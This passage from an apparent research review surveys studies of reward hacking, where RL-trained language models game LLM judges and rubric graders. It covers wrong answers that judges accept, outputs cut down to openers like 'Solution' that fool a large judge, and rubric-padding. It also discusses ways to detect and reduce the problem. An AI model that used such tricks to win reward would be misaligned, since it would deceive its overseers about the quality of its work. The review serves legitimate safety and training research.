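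In October 2026, Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested the grader's ability more directly. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with several language models as judges. The judge read the problem and the solution, without a reference, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the relative probability the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No". This task is simpler than marking reasoning against a rubric, and the judge could not work through the problem in writing.

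The table shows how the 0.5-billion-parameter policy performed on 200 test problems over 150 updates, or just 9,600 rollouts. At the start, it solved 33 percent of the problems.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62 to 100 percent | 2 percent |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59 to 94 percent | 21 percent |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60 to 91 percent | 11 percent |
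| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60 to 88 percent | 30 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68 to 100 percent | 9 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47 to 58 percent | 33 percent |

Within each family, the larger judge did less damage, but size was a poor guide across families, since the three largest judges performed very differently. Even the best judge left the policy's accuracy where it began, although this policy gained little from the answer reward either. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy is the better test because the answer reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but with the Qwen 7B judge it finished at its starting level of 61 percent.

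The accepted wrong answers were ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy adds these up to 31 instead of 41. Such answers don't look like exploits, so a check for filler or odd formatting would not catch them.

A much larger judge can fail more crudely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with a reference solution. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy ended up writing openers such as "Solution" or a promise to solve the problem step by step. Qwen's PRM gave a perfect score to almost the same promise in March 2026.

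Having the judge reason before it answers seems to reduce the drop in quality but not prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared 1.7-billion-parameter judges with and without reasoning. Policies trained on either kind eventually earned very high rewards, but when a stronger model regraded their work, quality had dropped steeply with the non-reasoning judges and less steeply with the reasoning ones.

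### When the rubric is the weak point

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a grader misapplying the rubric and a rubric leaving out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

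A panel of three leading models regraded the responses every 25 updates. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39 to 65 percent | rises from 63 to 75 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21 percent, no upward trend | 19 to 28 percent, no upward trend |

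By the end of training with the weak grader, the policy was mostly learning to earn credit it did not deserve. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on the medical questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept its gain.

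This is good evidence that a better grader reduces hacking, but it doesn't explain the collapse in Tan and colleagues' run. Their grader, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the panel on about 90 percent of criteria before training, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 92 percent and well above GPT-4o-mini, so a check of this kind would probably have classed it as strong.

Training against even the strong grader did not improve the responses overall. Panel models comparing medical answers chose the trained policy's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

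This may be because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can score well on such rubrics by writing more. These comparisons rely on language models as judges, and each setup had only one training run, but the direction was the same in all four main runs.

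Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. The method depends on a detailed rubric, so it would probably be less useful with a general one like Tan and colleagues'.

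In later work, *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out random criteria at each update. Leaving out criteria would not obviously help if all the criteria share a fault, such as not penalizing padding.

### Rubric rewards that worked

The closest counterexample to the collapse is *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. *QED-Nano* used the same grader, GPT-OSS-20B, as the only source of reward, and also used GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per update and no KL penalty. Yet the training reward and the scores on two proof benchmarks rose together, and an experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The finished model also scored 67.5 percent on a benchmark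 of problems with checkable answers, up from 57.5 percent before reinforcement learning.

The most obvious difference is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate seven-point rubric for each problem. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and faults that cap the score. An unrelated vector exercise would match none of these checkpoints. But the policy, the problems and the length limit of 50,000 tokens were also different, so the rubrics may not fully explain the result.

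Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, also had success with rubrics written for each problem, which they used to address right answers reached through bad reasoning. In a "miracle step", the solution makes no progress and then states the correct result without deriving it. In one response, the model tries two pairs of functions that fail, then writes down the right pair, checks it for n = 1 and presents the problem as solved.

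Memorization may explain some of these jumps. When Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem and scored sample solutions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce those scores, then used it in place of the answer reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO. On all four mathematics benchmarks, the resulting policy beat one trained on the answer reward, including when a program checked only the final answers.

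The gains were larger when the reasoning also had to be sound. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the rubric-trained policy produced at least one sound and correct solution for 62.6 percent of problems, compared with 26.7 percent for the policy trained on the answer reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged soundness, which could have favoured the rubric-trained policy because its grader had learned from Gemini's scores. However, human annotators agreed with Gemini's verdicts 88 percent of the time and found no sign of this bias.

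The responses got longer. Yuan and colleagues argue that this was not hacking, because longer responses were less likely to be correct (the correlation was −0.24). But we would also expect a negative correlation if the policy were padding wrong solutions. A better test would be whether the grader scored longer wrong solutions higher than shorter ones.

The run was also fairly short, at 200 updates with a batch size of 512 and eight responses per question. If the batch size counts responses, the policy sampled about 102,000 responses, a third of the number at which Tan and colleagues' run began to diverge. If it counts questions, the policy sampled about 819,000, and the run would be much stronger evidence that a rubric reward can stay stable.
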